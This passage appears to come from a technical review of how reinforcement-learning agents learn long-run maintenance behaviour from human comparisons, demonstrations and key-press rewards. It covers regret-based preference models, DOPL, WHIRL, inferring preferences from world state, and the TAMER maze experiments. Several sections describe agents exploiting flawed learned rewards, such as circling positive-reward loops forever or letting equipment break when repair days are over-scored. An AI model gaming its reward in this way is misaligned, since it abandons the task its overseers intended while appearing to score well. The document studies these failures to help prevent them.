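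The researchers removed 58 of the 143 participants who scored poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who had preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 comparisons.

Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. The measure was cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. The loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50, 54 and 56 per cent for the actual choices, so both models left much of people's behaviour unexplained.

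The researchers also fitted a model with a free weight for each part of the regret formula, and it scored 0.55. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the end state received a weight of 0.94 and the starting state 0.53, about half of what the regret model implies for the starting state. These people weighed the state a clip ended in almost as heavily as what happened during the clip.

The better preference model, based on regret, also led to better policies, mainly when data was scarce. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, it produced near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better.

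Partial return had looked far worse on an earlier batch of data, where its policies always did worse than random driving. The researchers then collected extra comparisons to help it, including pairs of clips that reached the end of the episode at different times. Such pairs help determine the constant offset that equal-length clips leave undetermined. Much of the early failure was therefore probably due to the episodes having an end, and a maintenance task, which has no end, would not reproduce it.

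The weight of 0.94 is probably optimistic for maintenance, because the participants could see the whole map, including every sheep, and had practised driving on it. A photograph of a ventilation unit does not show how many days its filter has left. The delivery game doesn't test whether people give an end state its proper weight when it is hard to see.

### Mistaking regret for reward

Most systems still fit their reward models on the assumption that people choose by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people choose by regret instead, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage function rather than a reward function. The optimal advantage function gives an action a score of 0 if it is the best available and a negative score otherwise. For the ventilation unit under average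 reward, running at a wear of 19 has an advantage of −8.5, cleaning too early at a wear of 10 has an advantage of −0.45, and every action the careful policy takes has an advantage of 0.

If the fit is perfect, using this function as the reward does no harm. The highest score in every state is 0, so the best possible total is also 0, and the agent can reach it only by taking a best action every time. This holds for any discount factor, including 0. The penalty for a breakage now falls on the day when the agent should have cleaned the filter, so even an agent that considers only the immediate reward would clean it. The 2023 paper offers this as a reason why preference training that treats each reply in a conversation as a separate task works well for language models.

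The result also holds for average reward. With advantages as rewards, the careful policy averages 0 and the neglectful policy loses 8.5 every 30 days, an average of −0.283 per day. This gap equals the difference between their original averages, 0.95 and 0.667.

Real fits have errors, so the best score in a state may be above or below 0. Knox and colleagues found that the effect depends on loops, stretches of behaviour that begin and end in the same state. If any loop has a positive total, an agent that treats the function as reward can repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task as soon as it can. They compared this agent with one that picks the highest-scoring action in each state, in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid tasks. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better.

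In a continuing task, the agent can choose which loop to repeat but not whether to stop. The ventilation unit's maintenance cycles are such loops. The paper notes that where chance is involved, the equivalent of the best loop is the long-run pattern of behaviour with the highest average reward. An error shared by every state doesn't change which loop is best, but an error confined to some states can. Suppose the fitted function scores each repair day 1 too high, perhaps because evaluators rarely saw repair days next to ordinary ones. The neglectful cycle then totals −8.5 + 10 = 1.5, and an agent that maximises average reward will let the unit break repeatedly.

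An agent that picks the highest-scoring action in each state would avoid this error, because it has no choice to make during repairs and running at a wear of 19 still scores −8.5. Subtracting a constant in each state, so that the best action there always scores 0, would also remove the error. Knox and colleagues advise against that correction because it could change the best policy if people had actually chosen by partial return. For the ventilation unit, for instance, partial return scores running 1 and cleaning 0 at every level of wear. After the correction, running scores 0 and cleaning −1, so the best policy is never to clean.

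Advantages also go out of date when the equipment changes. If somebody fits a filter that lasts 40 days, a score of −8.5 for running at a wear of 19 becomes wrong, while a reward of 1 for each day of service is still right. Such changes are likely over the life of a building.

### When slow decay goes unnoticed

An evaluator comparing two clips of equal length will favour neglect when the extra reward from skipping upkeep outweighs the damage they see in the end state, given how much weight they put on it. For X and Y, the extra reward is 1 and the damage is 9.5, so an evaluator who gives the end state even 11 per cent of its proper weight will lean towards Y. In this example, evaluators will favour neglect only if they cannot see the end state or give it almost no weight.

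Longer clips can make up for this if the consequences arrive soon. If both clips continue for a sixth day, the partial returns are equal at 5. On the seventh day Y moves ahead by 6 to 5, because X is in repair. If skipping a job instead caused a ten-day failure a year later, the clips would have to last more than a year. A five-day clip might show nothing wrong, even though under average reward the skipped job would still lower the value of the end state by roughly ten days' reward, since delay doesn't shrink the loss.

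Choices that favour neglect don't always produce a neglectful agent. Suppose evaluators choose purely by partial return, and the reward model learns from their choices that running is good and repair is not. An agent that maximises the average of this reward will learn from experience that skipping cleaning leads to repair, and will start to clean. The agent will still neglect cleaning if it is too myopic to learn this, or if it chooses actions directly from the learned scores. It may also neglect cleaning if no clip showed the eventual failure, because the data then don't determine how bad failure is. This last case is the most likely one for slow-decaying states, which may take longer to fail than the whole training period.

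### How much evaluators need to know

Regret compares behaviour with the best possible behaviour, so the model seems to assume that evaluators know how the system works and how best to run it. Knox and colleagues accept in their 2022 paper that this assumption will hold less well where people lack expertise. They designed the delivery game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find, and regret still predicted choices better than partial return did. This is some evidence that rough knowledge is enough, although the participants had passed a test on the rules.

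Mistaken beliefs are more damaging than vague ones. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of an evaluator who approves of a robot moving left because they wrongly believe that if it leaves the left edge of a grid, it will reappear on the right, next to some treasure. A learner that assumes regret and knows that the edge is a wall must conclude that the evaluator likes moving left for its own sake.

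Bootstrapped return fits two functions at once, one for reward and one for what the evaluator expects to happen after the clip. The evaluator's false belief goes into the second function, which the learner can then discard. For example, an evaluator who wrongly thought that filters last 100 days could still teach an agent that running is good and repair is bad, and the agent would find out for itself when to clean.

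Marklund and Van Roy work out when each method would recover a suitable reward from unlimited data, assuming that the learner knows how the system really behaves where the method requires it:

| How evaluators choose | Fitted with partial return | Fitted with regret | Fitted with bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
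| Regret, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Fitting with bootstrapped return is at least as good as the alternatives in every row. Every method fails in one row, where evaluators judge an action by where they believe it leads, even when the clip shows it leading somewhere else. The objection is therefore serious if evaluators judge decisions, but much weaker if they judge the state they see at the end. The delivery game doesn't distinguish these two kinds of evaluator, because every move in it had a predictable result.

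Learning with bootstrapped return takes a lot of data. In a simulation with a 25-square grid and three-step clips, Marklund and Van Roy needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error in the reward to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the differences between end states were larger. In maintenance these differences can be very large, as with the 9.5 for a broken unit compared with 1 for a day of service.

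Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the evaluator's expectations then cancel out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on a similar property. It simulates preferences between whole runs that start and end in the same state, although this makes it harder to tell which actions deserve the credit. For the ventilation unit, whole runs would be complete cycles from one clean filter to the next, and these differ in length. The neglectful cycle has the higher partial return, 20 against 19, but it takes 30 days instead of 20, so evaluators would have to compare service per day.

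Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, make a weaker demand on evaluators. SP3O is an algorithm that trains a policy directly from comparisons of clips, without a reward model. Its preference model lies between partial return and regret:

score = discounted reward inside the clip + γ^(L−1) × (expected later reward under the policy being watched + error)

Here L is the length of the clip, and the later reward includes the reward from the clip's last step. Evaluators only need to guess how the agent they are watching will carry on, and the clip gives them some idea of that. They don't need to know the best policy.

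This changes which behaviour they should approve of. If we apply the same idea to average reward, an evaluator who expects the neglectful policy to continue should favour cleaning as soon as the wear exceeds 2, because otherwise the agent will let the unit break. Once the agent is careful, cleaning that early is wasteful. Old comparisons therefore go out of date as the policy improves, and SP3O needs new ones throughout training.

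Assmus and colleagues also derive a trade-off in clip length. If evaluators can watch N steps in total, the error in estimating a policy's value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

where ν is the largest error an evaluator can make about later reward. Longer clips mean fewer comparisons, which increases the first term, but they reduce the second. At γ = 0.99, a 5-step clip leaves 96 per cent of the evaluator's error in place and a 50-step clip leaves 61 per cent. The reduction comes entirely from discounting, so an evaluator judging by average reward would get none of it.

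In tests on three simulated robots, SP3O with at least one choice of clip length beat three rival algorithms on the longest runs. On one of the robots, the best clip length increased with the amount of behaviour that evaluators could watch, as the formula predicts. But the evaluators were simulated too, and the program took their forecasts of later reward from what happened next in the run. The tests therefore show that good forecasts are useful, but not whether people can make them.

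For states that decay slowly, knowing how the system works may matter less than being able to see its condition. An evaluator might know exactly how filters wear but be unable to see the wear in the clips, and so think every starting level from 0 to 15 equally likely. By that evaluator's estimate, five days of running would end, on average, in a state worth −1.16, giving a score of 3.84, compared with 4 for running four days and then cleaning. The evaluator would choose the clip with the cleaning 54 per cent of the time, whether the filter was new or one day from failure.

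## Algorithms that learn long-run upkeep from comparisons or demonstrations

An evaluator who can't tell how worn a filter is can still say whether the ventilation unit is working. An algorithm could ask people only for judgements like this and learn from experience how neglect leads to failure. A few algorithms work roughly this way, but most preference-learning theory assumes that the task restarts repeatedly.

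### Guarantees that depend on restarts

Most results in that theory are bounds on learning regret, which is different from the regret of a clip. Learning regret is the total reward an algorithm loses while it learns, compared with a policy that was good from the start. If learning regret grows more slowly than the length of training, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) defines its problem in episodes of fixed length, and newer work does the same. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026), Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao run two policies from the same starting state in every episode and ask which run was better. They prove that one answer per episode is enough for the average loss to approach zero. They also cite an average-reward result for the same class of problems, but it relies on numerical rewards.

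*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers M sources of feedback, each of which may deviate from an ideal evaluator by a total of ω over E episodes. Constants aside, the paper's algorithm has a learning regret of at most √(E/M) + ω, while an algorithm that ignores the deviations can lose as much as ω√E. With 10,000 episodes, four sources and an ω of 20, these values are 70 and 2,000. Every episode starts from one fixed state, and the evaluators compare the agent's run with a separate run by a reference policy. This setup doesn't fit building maintenance, because a building can't be returned to the same state for a second run.

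Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, come closer to a continuing task. They study comparisons that change what happens next, as when the two items that a website shows a user affect what the user looks for afterwards. For E episodes of H steps, with S states and K items to choose from, they prove that the best achievable learning regret is of order

H × (SK)^(1/3) × E^(2/3)

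once there are enough episodes. If the comparisons had no effect on later states, this would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3), which is 10 for episodes of 1,000 steps.

Dividing by the total number of steps, HE, gives a loss per step of order (SK/E)^(1/3), which falls only as the number of episodes grows. A continuing task is a single episode, so E = 1 and the guarantee does not rule out the maximum loss on every step, however long the algorithm runs.

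### Comparing items that decay at the same time

The main exception is *DOPL* (Xiong, Dinesha and colleagues, 2024), which studies restless bandits. A restless bandit models many items that change state whether or not anyone attends to them. Only a few can receive attention at once. For example, a technician might look after 20 ventilation units but have time to visit only eight each day.

DOPL is an algorithm for a version of the problem in which an agent attends to B of N items at each step. The agent sees the state of every item but doesn't know how the states will change. It tries to maximize long-run average reward, but it never observes a reward, only comparisons between items it has just attended to. The outcomes of these comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. DOPL divides time into "episodes" and updates its policy between them. Items keep their states from one episode to the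 next, so the task is continuing.

DOPL first estimates how each item changes, with and without attention, by counting how often each state led to each possible next state. It then puts an error margin around each estimated probability. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many.

It then converts preferences into rewards. It fixes one item in one state as a reference, and if evaluators prefer some other item and state to the reference with probability F, then

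reward = reference reward + ln(F / (1 − F))

A preference of 0.7 means 0.85 more reward than the reference, and a preference of 0.5 means the same reward. The reference reward remains unknown, but it is a constant offset, so in a continuing task it doesn't change which policy is best.

Many items never meet the reference in a comparison, so DOPL infers the missing results from others. Suppose evaluators prefer A to B with probability 0.7 and B to C with probability 0.6. The odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model odds multiply along a chain, so the odds of A over C are 3.5, and the probability is 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78. (DOPL itself assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which limits every preference to 0.73 or less, so this example needs a wider range.)

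Because of this inference, B attended items need only B − 1 comparisons, enough to link them all. The technician's eight units need seven comparisons instead of 28. Inference is less accurate, since the error in an inferred probability can be up to 1.3 times the sum of the errors in the two probabilities it came from. DOPL keeps whichever estimate, direct or inferred, has the smaller margin of error.

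The last step is to decide which items to attend to. Planning for all of them jointly is impractical, since 20 items with three states each have about 3.5 billion joint states. DOPL therefore limits attention to B items on average rather than at every step. This turns the problem into a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. Its unknowns are the long-run shares of time that each item spends in each state, with and without attention. Each item's shares must add up to 1, and the item must enter each state as often as it leaves it.

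The linear programme's solution may call for visits to ten units one day and six the next, so DOPL turns it into an index policy, which gives every item a priority, called its index, and attends to the B items with the highest. An item's index is the fraction of the time that the solution would attend to it when it is in its current state. If the solution attends to a unit on 90 per cent of the days when it is filthy and 5 per cent of the days when it is clean, the unit's index is 0.9 when filthy and 0.05 when clean.

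DOPL is optimistic by design. It adds the error margin to each estimated preference and plans with the most favourable changes of state that the data allow, so it tries options with little data. For upkeep, this means assuming that an item can survive neglect until the data show otherwise.

### The guarantee and the simulations

Xiong and colleagues prove that after T steps, with probability at least 1 − 2ε, DOPL's learning regret is at most of order

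(2c + 4B / (1 − D)) × √(2NST × ln(8NST/ε))

where S is the number of states per item and c is a constant that grows as preferences approach certainty. D measures how much the present state of the whole system determines the next one. The lemmas behind the theorem give N where the theorem has √N, but the dependence on T is the same in both. Learning regret grows like √(T ln T), so the loss per step falls towards zero without any restarts. Running for a million steps instead of 10,000 cuts it by a factor of about eight. The loss is relative to an index policy that knows the true rewards and probabilities, because finding the true optimum is intractable.

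This guarantee is useless for items that wear out slowly, because the bound becomes infinite. D is below 1 only if any two states of the whole system can lead to a common state in one step under the policy in use. When a filter is neglected, a wear of 3 becomes 4 and a wear of 10 becomes 11, so the two states share no next state and D is 1. A condition defined over many steps might fix the proof, but the constant would probably grow with the time an item takes to wear out.

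The simulations don't test slow decay either. Xiong and colleagues simulated 10 app users, 20 patients with sleep apnoea and 20 mothers in a health programme. The agent could attend to four, eight and ten of them respectively. In the app simulation, a highly engaged user whom nobody contacts has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to the lowest state in one step, even though that state supposedly means more than a month without opening the app.

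In all three simulations, DOPL came close to an ideal policy that knew the rewards and probabilities. It beat random choice and three methods that first fitted a reward to the comparisons, and it was the only method whose loss per step kept shrinking. A program generated the comparisons from the Bradley-Terry model, so these results show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. The simulations did not test whether people's comparisons would fit the model.

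### How DOPL accounts for neglect

In the basic model, an item earns reward only while the agent attends to it, and only attended items enter comparisons. An agent that neglects a ventilation unit therefore receives no penalty or complaint that day. The harm appears later, if the agent returns to the unit and evaluators compare it with a cleaner one.

Taken literally, this rule would let most of the building's units fail. If each unit earns at most 1 and the technician visits eight a day, the highest possible total is 8, which the technician could reach by visiting the same eight units forever and never visiting the other twelve.

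The linear programme, however, departs from the rule by counting an item's reward in every state, whether or not the item is attended, so twelve failed units would lower the total. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) also defines reward as a function of an item's state alone. This is the right choice for upkeep, since people breathe the air from all 20 units. Xiong and colleagues note that their preference model can be extended to give unattended items a reward.

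For states that decay slowly, DOPL has the same advantage as bootstrapped return. Evaluators only have to judge whether a unit works, and the algorithm learns from its own records when a neglected unit will break. But these records must show how worn every unit is at every step, including units nobody has visited for weeks. A health programme that makes automated calls gets such data from its call logs. A building would need a sensor on every filter, and no sensor exists for many kinds of slow decay.

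Evaluators must also judge only the present condition, because the algorithm accounts for future effects itself. Suppose they mark the ventilation unit down by 0.05 for each unit of wear, which is how much that wear lowers its differential value under the careful policy. An algorithm that treats these marks as reward counts the future harm from wear twice, once in the marks and again in its planning. Its best policy is then to clean after every five days of running, which reduces the true average reward from 0.95 to 0.83. In the delivery game, however, many people seemed to take the future into account.

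### Demonstrations without a discount factor

When people already do a job well, an algorithm can learn from their demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. Most methods assume that the demonstrator discounts future reward and that the learner knows the discount factor.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can badly distort the inferred preferences. Suppose a caretaker gives up a day's service for a job that prevents a ten-day failure a year later. At γ = 0.99 this trade isn't worthwhile, so a learner that assumed this value would have to infer that she enjoys the job or considers failures far worse than the loss of service alone.

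*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (Wu, Ke and Wu, 2023) removes the discount factor by assuming that the demonstrator maximises average reward. The method describes behaviour by the long-run averages of chosen features, such as the share of days a ventilation unit spends running, being cleaned or in repair. Under a careful caretaker, these shares might be 95, 5 and 0 per cent. The learner guesses a reward for each feature and trains a policy on those rewards. If the policy leaves the unit in repair a third of the time, the learner lowers the reward for repair days and trains again, repeating this process until the policy's averages match the caretaker's.

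Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so the method chooses among them by maximum entropy, which favours the most random policy that matches the averages. To save time, it trains the policy only partly between adjustments. Wu and colleagues prove that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, so halving the error takes four times as many. In tests on simulated robots, their algorithms generally outperformed earlier ones and recovered the reward with notably less error.

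The method assumes that the caretaker is completely patient instead of assuming a discount factor, and this assumption can also be wrong. If she skips maintenance because next year feels remote, the learner will infer that she doesn't mind the failure that follows. The proofs also require every policy to spend some share of its time in every state. A caretaker who never lets anything break doesn't meet this condition, and her behaviour shows that a breakage is bad without showing how bad.

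### Demonstrations for thousands of items

Nobody can demonstrate the care of thousands of items one at a time. In *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) worked on this problem with Armman, an Indian nonprofit that sends weekly recorded health messages to women during and after pregnancy. Some women stop listening, and staff can phone only a few of them. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) describes years of field use of restless bandits in such programmes.

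The data that Jain and colleagues used had 71 calls a week for 2,127 eligible women. The existing reward was 1 if a woman had listened to that week's message and 0 otherwise. It gave similar priority to women at very different levels of risk, although Armman considered calls to low-risk women much less valuable.

The WHIRL algorithm starts from an instruction about groups, such as "move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to groups 2 and 3". It rewrites ten weeks of records to match, choosing at random which women in each group lose or gain a call, and treats the result as an expert's demonstration. It then adjusts the reward for each woman in each state until an index policy would be likely to make the rewritten calls. Finally, it simulates the coming weeks, and a manager approves the new rewards or gives another instruction.

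Writing suitable rewards by hand was hard. Jain and colleagues tried giving low-risk women the same reward whether or not they listened, so that calling them would gain nothing. In simulation, this left 388 of the 597 high-risk women with no chance of receiving a call. With WHIRL's rewards, only seven of them had no chance of a call.

Another instruction was to shift calls from women who had heard at least two of the last three messages, or only the latest, to women who had heard none, or only one of the two earlier messages. Under the learned rewards, women who had heard the first two but missed the latest also received more calls. If such a woman misses the next message, she joins a group the manager wanted to help. The learned rewards apparently led the planner to intervene before the decline, although the manager had not specified this.

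The gains in listening were often small. When the instruction limited how many calls could move each week, high-risk women received 18 per cent more calls, but their listening rose by only 0.3 per cent. All these results come from simulations based on real records, and Jain and colleagues say more work is needed before deployment. WHIRL also discounts future reward, so it lacks the advantage of the average-reward method.

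### What a well-kept place reveals

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes how a robot can infer what people care about from the state in which they have left a place, without comparisons or demonstrations. In one example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the middle, and its instructions don't mention the vase. But someone has been living in the room and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it.

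Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, works out how probable the observed state would be under each possible reward function:

P(state | reward) = sum of P(history | reward) over all histories that end in that state

It then searches for the reward that makes the observed state most probable. This is inverse reinforcement learning from only the final state of a demonstration.

Suppose an inspector checks the ventilation unit on a random day and thinks it equally likely that the unit has had the careful policy or the neglectful one. A cared-for unit always works, while a neglected one works on 20 days out of 30, so finding it working raises the probability of the careful policy from 50 to 60 per cent. Measuring the wear on a working unit adds no information, because it is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 19 under either policy. Finding ten units all working would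 raise the probability to 98 per cent, provided their cycles are independent.

What the inspector can infer also depends on the unit's age. If the unit was installed new 15 days ago, its wear is 15 under either policy, so the inspector cannot tell which policy was followed. If it is 25 days old and working, someone must have cleaned it, because a neglected unit would be under repair by then. Good condition is evidence of care only if it has lasted longer than it would have without care, which can take years for states that decay slowly.

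Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds, including one with a maintenance task in which a toy train stops unless it gets a new battery every ten steps. The robot finds the train running and one of two batteries gone, and its only instruction is to go to a door. The algorithm inferred that the person wanted the train to run, and the robot delivered the remaining battery before the train stopped. Two rival methods, which penalise the robot for side effects, let the train stop because they counted using the battery as a side effect. A robot that only avoids causing changes won't do the constant work that keeping a place as it is can require.

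The inference was less reliable about upkeep than about things to avoid. The algorithm has to assume how long the person has been acting, and Shah and colleagues varied this assumption. When the assumed time was too long, the robot still avoided the vase, because a vase that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence that the person was careful. But the robot became worse at keeping the train running. If the person had been there for 100 steps, the only history that fitted was that she had waited until the 98th to replace the battery, and no plausible reward explains that delay well. In another grid world, two apples in a basket suggested that the person was interested in apples if she had just arrived, but that she had very little interest in them if she had been there for 100 steps.

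*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) later described the observed state as a choice people made from all the states they could have left behind. A comparison between two clips is also a choice from a set of options, so a learner could in principle combine the two kinds of evidence.

The 2019 algorithm requires an exact model of how its environment works, and its designers chose by hand which features could matter. It also treats every existing condition as something people wanted, or at least didn't mind. The robot's starting state will usually receive the highest inferred reward. If people have put off a building's repairs for years because they couldn't afford them, the algorithm could therefore infer that they don't care about the repairs, and the robot would leave a broken boiler as it is.

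## Experiments with people training an agent by reward

In most of the tests so far, a program acted as the evaluator. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone instead had people reward and punish an agent while it moved. Some trained it on an episodic task and others on a continuing version of the same task. The article collects work from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) and *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). (Knox later led the research on regret as a model of preferences.) The agents were tiny by today's standards, but nobody appears to have repeated the comparison since.

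### From key presses to a plan

The evaluators in these studies, called trainers, did not compare clips. They pressed one key to reward the agent, worth 1, and another to punish it, worth −1, as often as they liked. The agents learned from the key presses through TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), an algorithm from an earlier paper by Knox and Stone (2009), *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. It repeats four steps:

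1. The agent acts, and the trainer presses a key or stays silent.
2. The program divides each press among the agent's most recent actions, because people take a moment to react. In the maze experiments below, it looked back between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds.
3. The program adjusts a reward model to predict how much reward this trainer gives for each action in each state.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

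TAMER never adds up future reward, so its discount factor is 0. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer has already looked ahead. Someone who sees the agent turn towards a dead end can punish the turn before the agent gets there. This kind of reward resembles the optimal advantage function.

The drawback is that the trainer has to know the right action in every situation. To teach a TAMER agent to maintain the ventilation unit, a trainer would have to reward cleaning when wear is 19 and punish cleaning when wear is 5.

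VI-TAMER keeps the first three steps and replaces the fourth with planning. It uses value iteration, a standard method for working out how much reward the agent can expect from each state onwards:

V(state) = the highest, over all actions, of [predicted human reward + γ × V(next state)]

This requires knowing where each action leads. In the maze, the program applied the formula to every state about 40 times between moves, so the agent's plan was never more than a few moves behind the trainer's latest key presses. Knox and Stone could therefore attribute differences in results between discount factors to the objective itself rather than to slow computation.

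The original TAMER learned nothing from silence, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention. The maze version updated its model on every step, so it treated silence as a reward of 0. Evaluators of a maintenance task are silent most of the time, so how an agent treats silence would have a large effect on what it learns from them.

### Generous trainers and endless loops

People tend to give more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on mountain car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers were rewarding agents that could not clear ten lines in a game.

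A recent pilot study found the same tendency in people judging recorded behaviour. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm, half of them clear failures. The ratio of positive to negative feedback averaged 1.71 when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had a cute one, though this difference may be due to chance (p = 0.061).

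This generosity causes trouble when an agent treats the feedback as reward to collect. Suppose the agent can walk in a circle that earns an average of 0.5 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. Suppose the goal is 19 steps away and the trainer gives a reward of 1 for every step towards it. Walking to the goal is worth only about 17, because reward stops when the episode ends. To make finishing worth more than circling, the trainer would have to add a bonus of about 39 at the goal, which means about 39 extra key presses for a single step.

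Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. At a discount factor of 1, repeating any loop with a positive total reward forever gives an infinite return, so no bonus for finishing can outweigh it. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the same problem for agents that learn by imitating an expert. If they receive a positive reward for each expert-like step, they may loop to collect more reward and never finish.

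### Training towards a goal that ends the episode

In the first experiment, Knox and Stone reused reward models from the 19 mountain-car trainers. They trained new agents on each model at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at a discount factor of 1, and 18 did at 0.99, meaning the car never reached the top in time.

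These agents were good at collecting reward. With all 19 models, the agent earned more predicted human reward per episode at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and all five were moving in loops.

But the trainers had given their feedback to agents that considered only immediate reward, and they might have behaved differently with agents that looked ahead. In the second experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk therefore trained VI-TAMER agents live, teaching a simulated robot frog to find water in a 30-cell maze whose shortest route took 19 moves. Each person trained one agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and these groups had 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 members, respectively. A session ended when the frog had reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

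Success fell as the discount factor rose. All ten trainers with a discount factor of 0 got the frog to the water five times, compared with five of ten at 0.9 and one of seven at 1. These counts are inferred from the published significance tests. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one circuit with positive total reward, so an agent maximising undiscounted reward would have circled forever. Half of the trainers who mostly punished had also created such a circuit.

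Some trainers noticed that praise wasn't working. One person in the group with a discount factor of 0.9 reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most people gave more punishment than reward, and within each group the agents that never reached the water had the most generous trainers.

### Why people reward loops

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found the same habit using a different task in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. They asked 39 people to teach virtual dogs to reach a house by a path without entering the garden. The participants saw single moves and responded to each on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to 1 (treats). Six of the moves formed a loop that went up the path and back through the garden. The responses to these six moves had a positive sum for 36 of the 39 people, and the average sum across all participants was 1.2.

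In a second experiment, 37 people taught a single dog over eight simulated days, and the dog walked the loop on the last day. Twenty-four of them still gave it a positive total reward. The average total fell to 0.67, partly because people gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the dog improved.

The participants understood what dogs like. In the first experiment, 92 per cent thought that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, roughly what the loop offered, to nothing at all. They seem to have meant "good dog" as information about the step the dog had just taken. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reached the same conclusion after three sets of experiments, in one of which people trained learning algorithms live. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) also recommends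 treating feedback as a comment on behaviour.

Seventeen of the 39 people in the first dog experiment tended to reward the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. This is poor teaching when the dog has a destination, because it can earn rewards by pacing back and forth on the path. For maintenance, it may be closer to the right approach. An agent keeping a room at 20°C has no further goal to reach, so rewarding it while the room is at 20°C describes the task correctly.

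### The same maze without an ending

Knox and Stone made the maze a continuing task by moving the frog back to the start whenever it reached the water and letting later reward count towards earlier moves. In the example above, an agent that keeps following the route now earns 1 on every step, which is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. Circling is still worth 50, so finishing is the better choice even without a bonus.

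Adding a constant to every reward does no harm in a continuing task, but rewarding some actions too generously still can. Suppose a trainer gives the ventilation agent 1 for each day of running and 2 for each cleaning, however worn the unit is. The careful policy then averages 1.05 a day, while an agent that cleans every day and never runs the unit averages 2. The maze experiment tested whether people's praise would give the loop through the water the highest average reward.

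The main result was that a high discount factor no longer ruined training when the task never ended. After exclusions, the groups at discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1 had 20, 21, 20, 23 and 23 trainers. At 0.99, 19 of 23 trainers got the frog to the water five times within 300 moves, the highest rate of any group. Fewer than half had managed this at 0.99 in the episodic version. At 0.9, 14 of 20 succeeded, and the groups at 0 and 0.7 did about as well. At 1, where the total reward in an endless task is no longer finite, 12 of 23 succeeded. Even the gap between 0.99 and 1 was only marginally significant (p = 0.057), so the experiment doesn't establish that 0.99 is the best setting.

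Trainers also no longer needed to be harsh. At discount factors up to 0.9, those who gave a higher proportion of reward tended to have more successful agents.

The episodic and continuing groups took part at different times, so the people in them may have differed. The groups with a discount factor of 0 provide a check, because an agent that ignores the future learns the same way in both versions. Among these, success was somewhat lower in the continuing group, which Knox and Stone attribute to chance or a weaker set of trainers. The gain at a discount factor of 0.99 is therefore unlikely to come from better trainers.

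### Learning the goal as well as the route

Knox and Stone tested what the successful agents had learned beyond the route. They were looking for a reason to prefer a high discount factor, which seems to have little advantage if every value below 1 works about equally well.

The experimenters first started each agent from ten different cells off the best route. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful agents reached the water within 100 moves from all ten cells. Agents trained with lower discount factors did so less often, although they may also have had less experience of those cells.

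Next, they blocked the route two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 agents at 0.99 found another way round, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1 and none at lower settings. Both tests left out agents that had failed in training. Of all 23 trainers in the 0.99 group, 18 produced an agent that passed the first test and nine produced one that passed the second.

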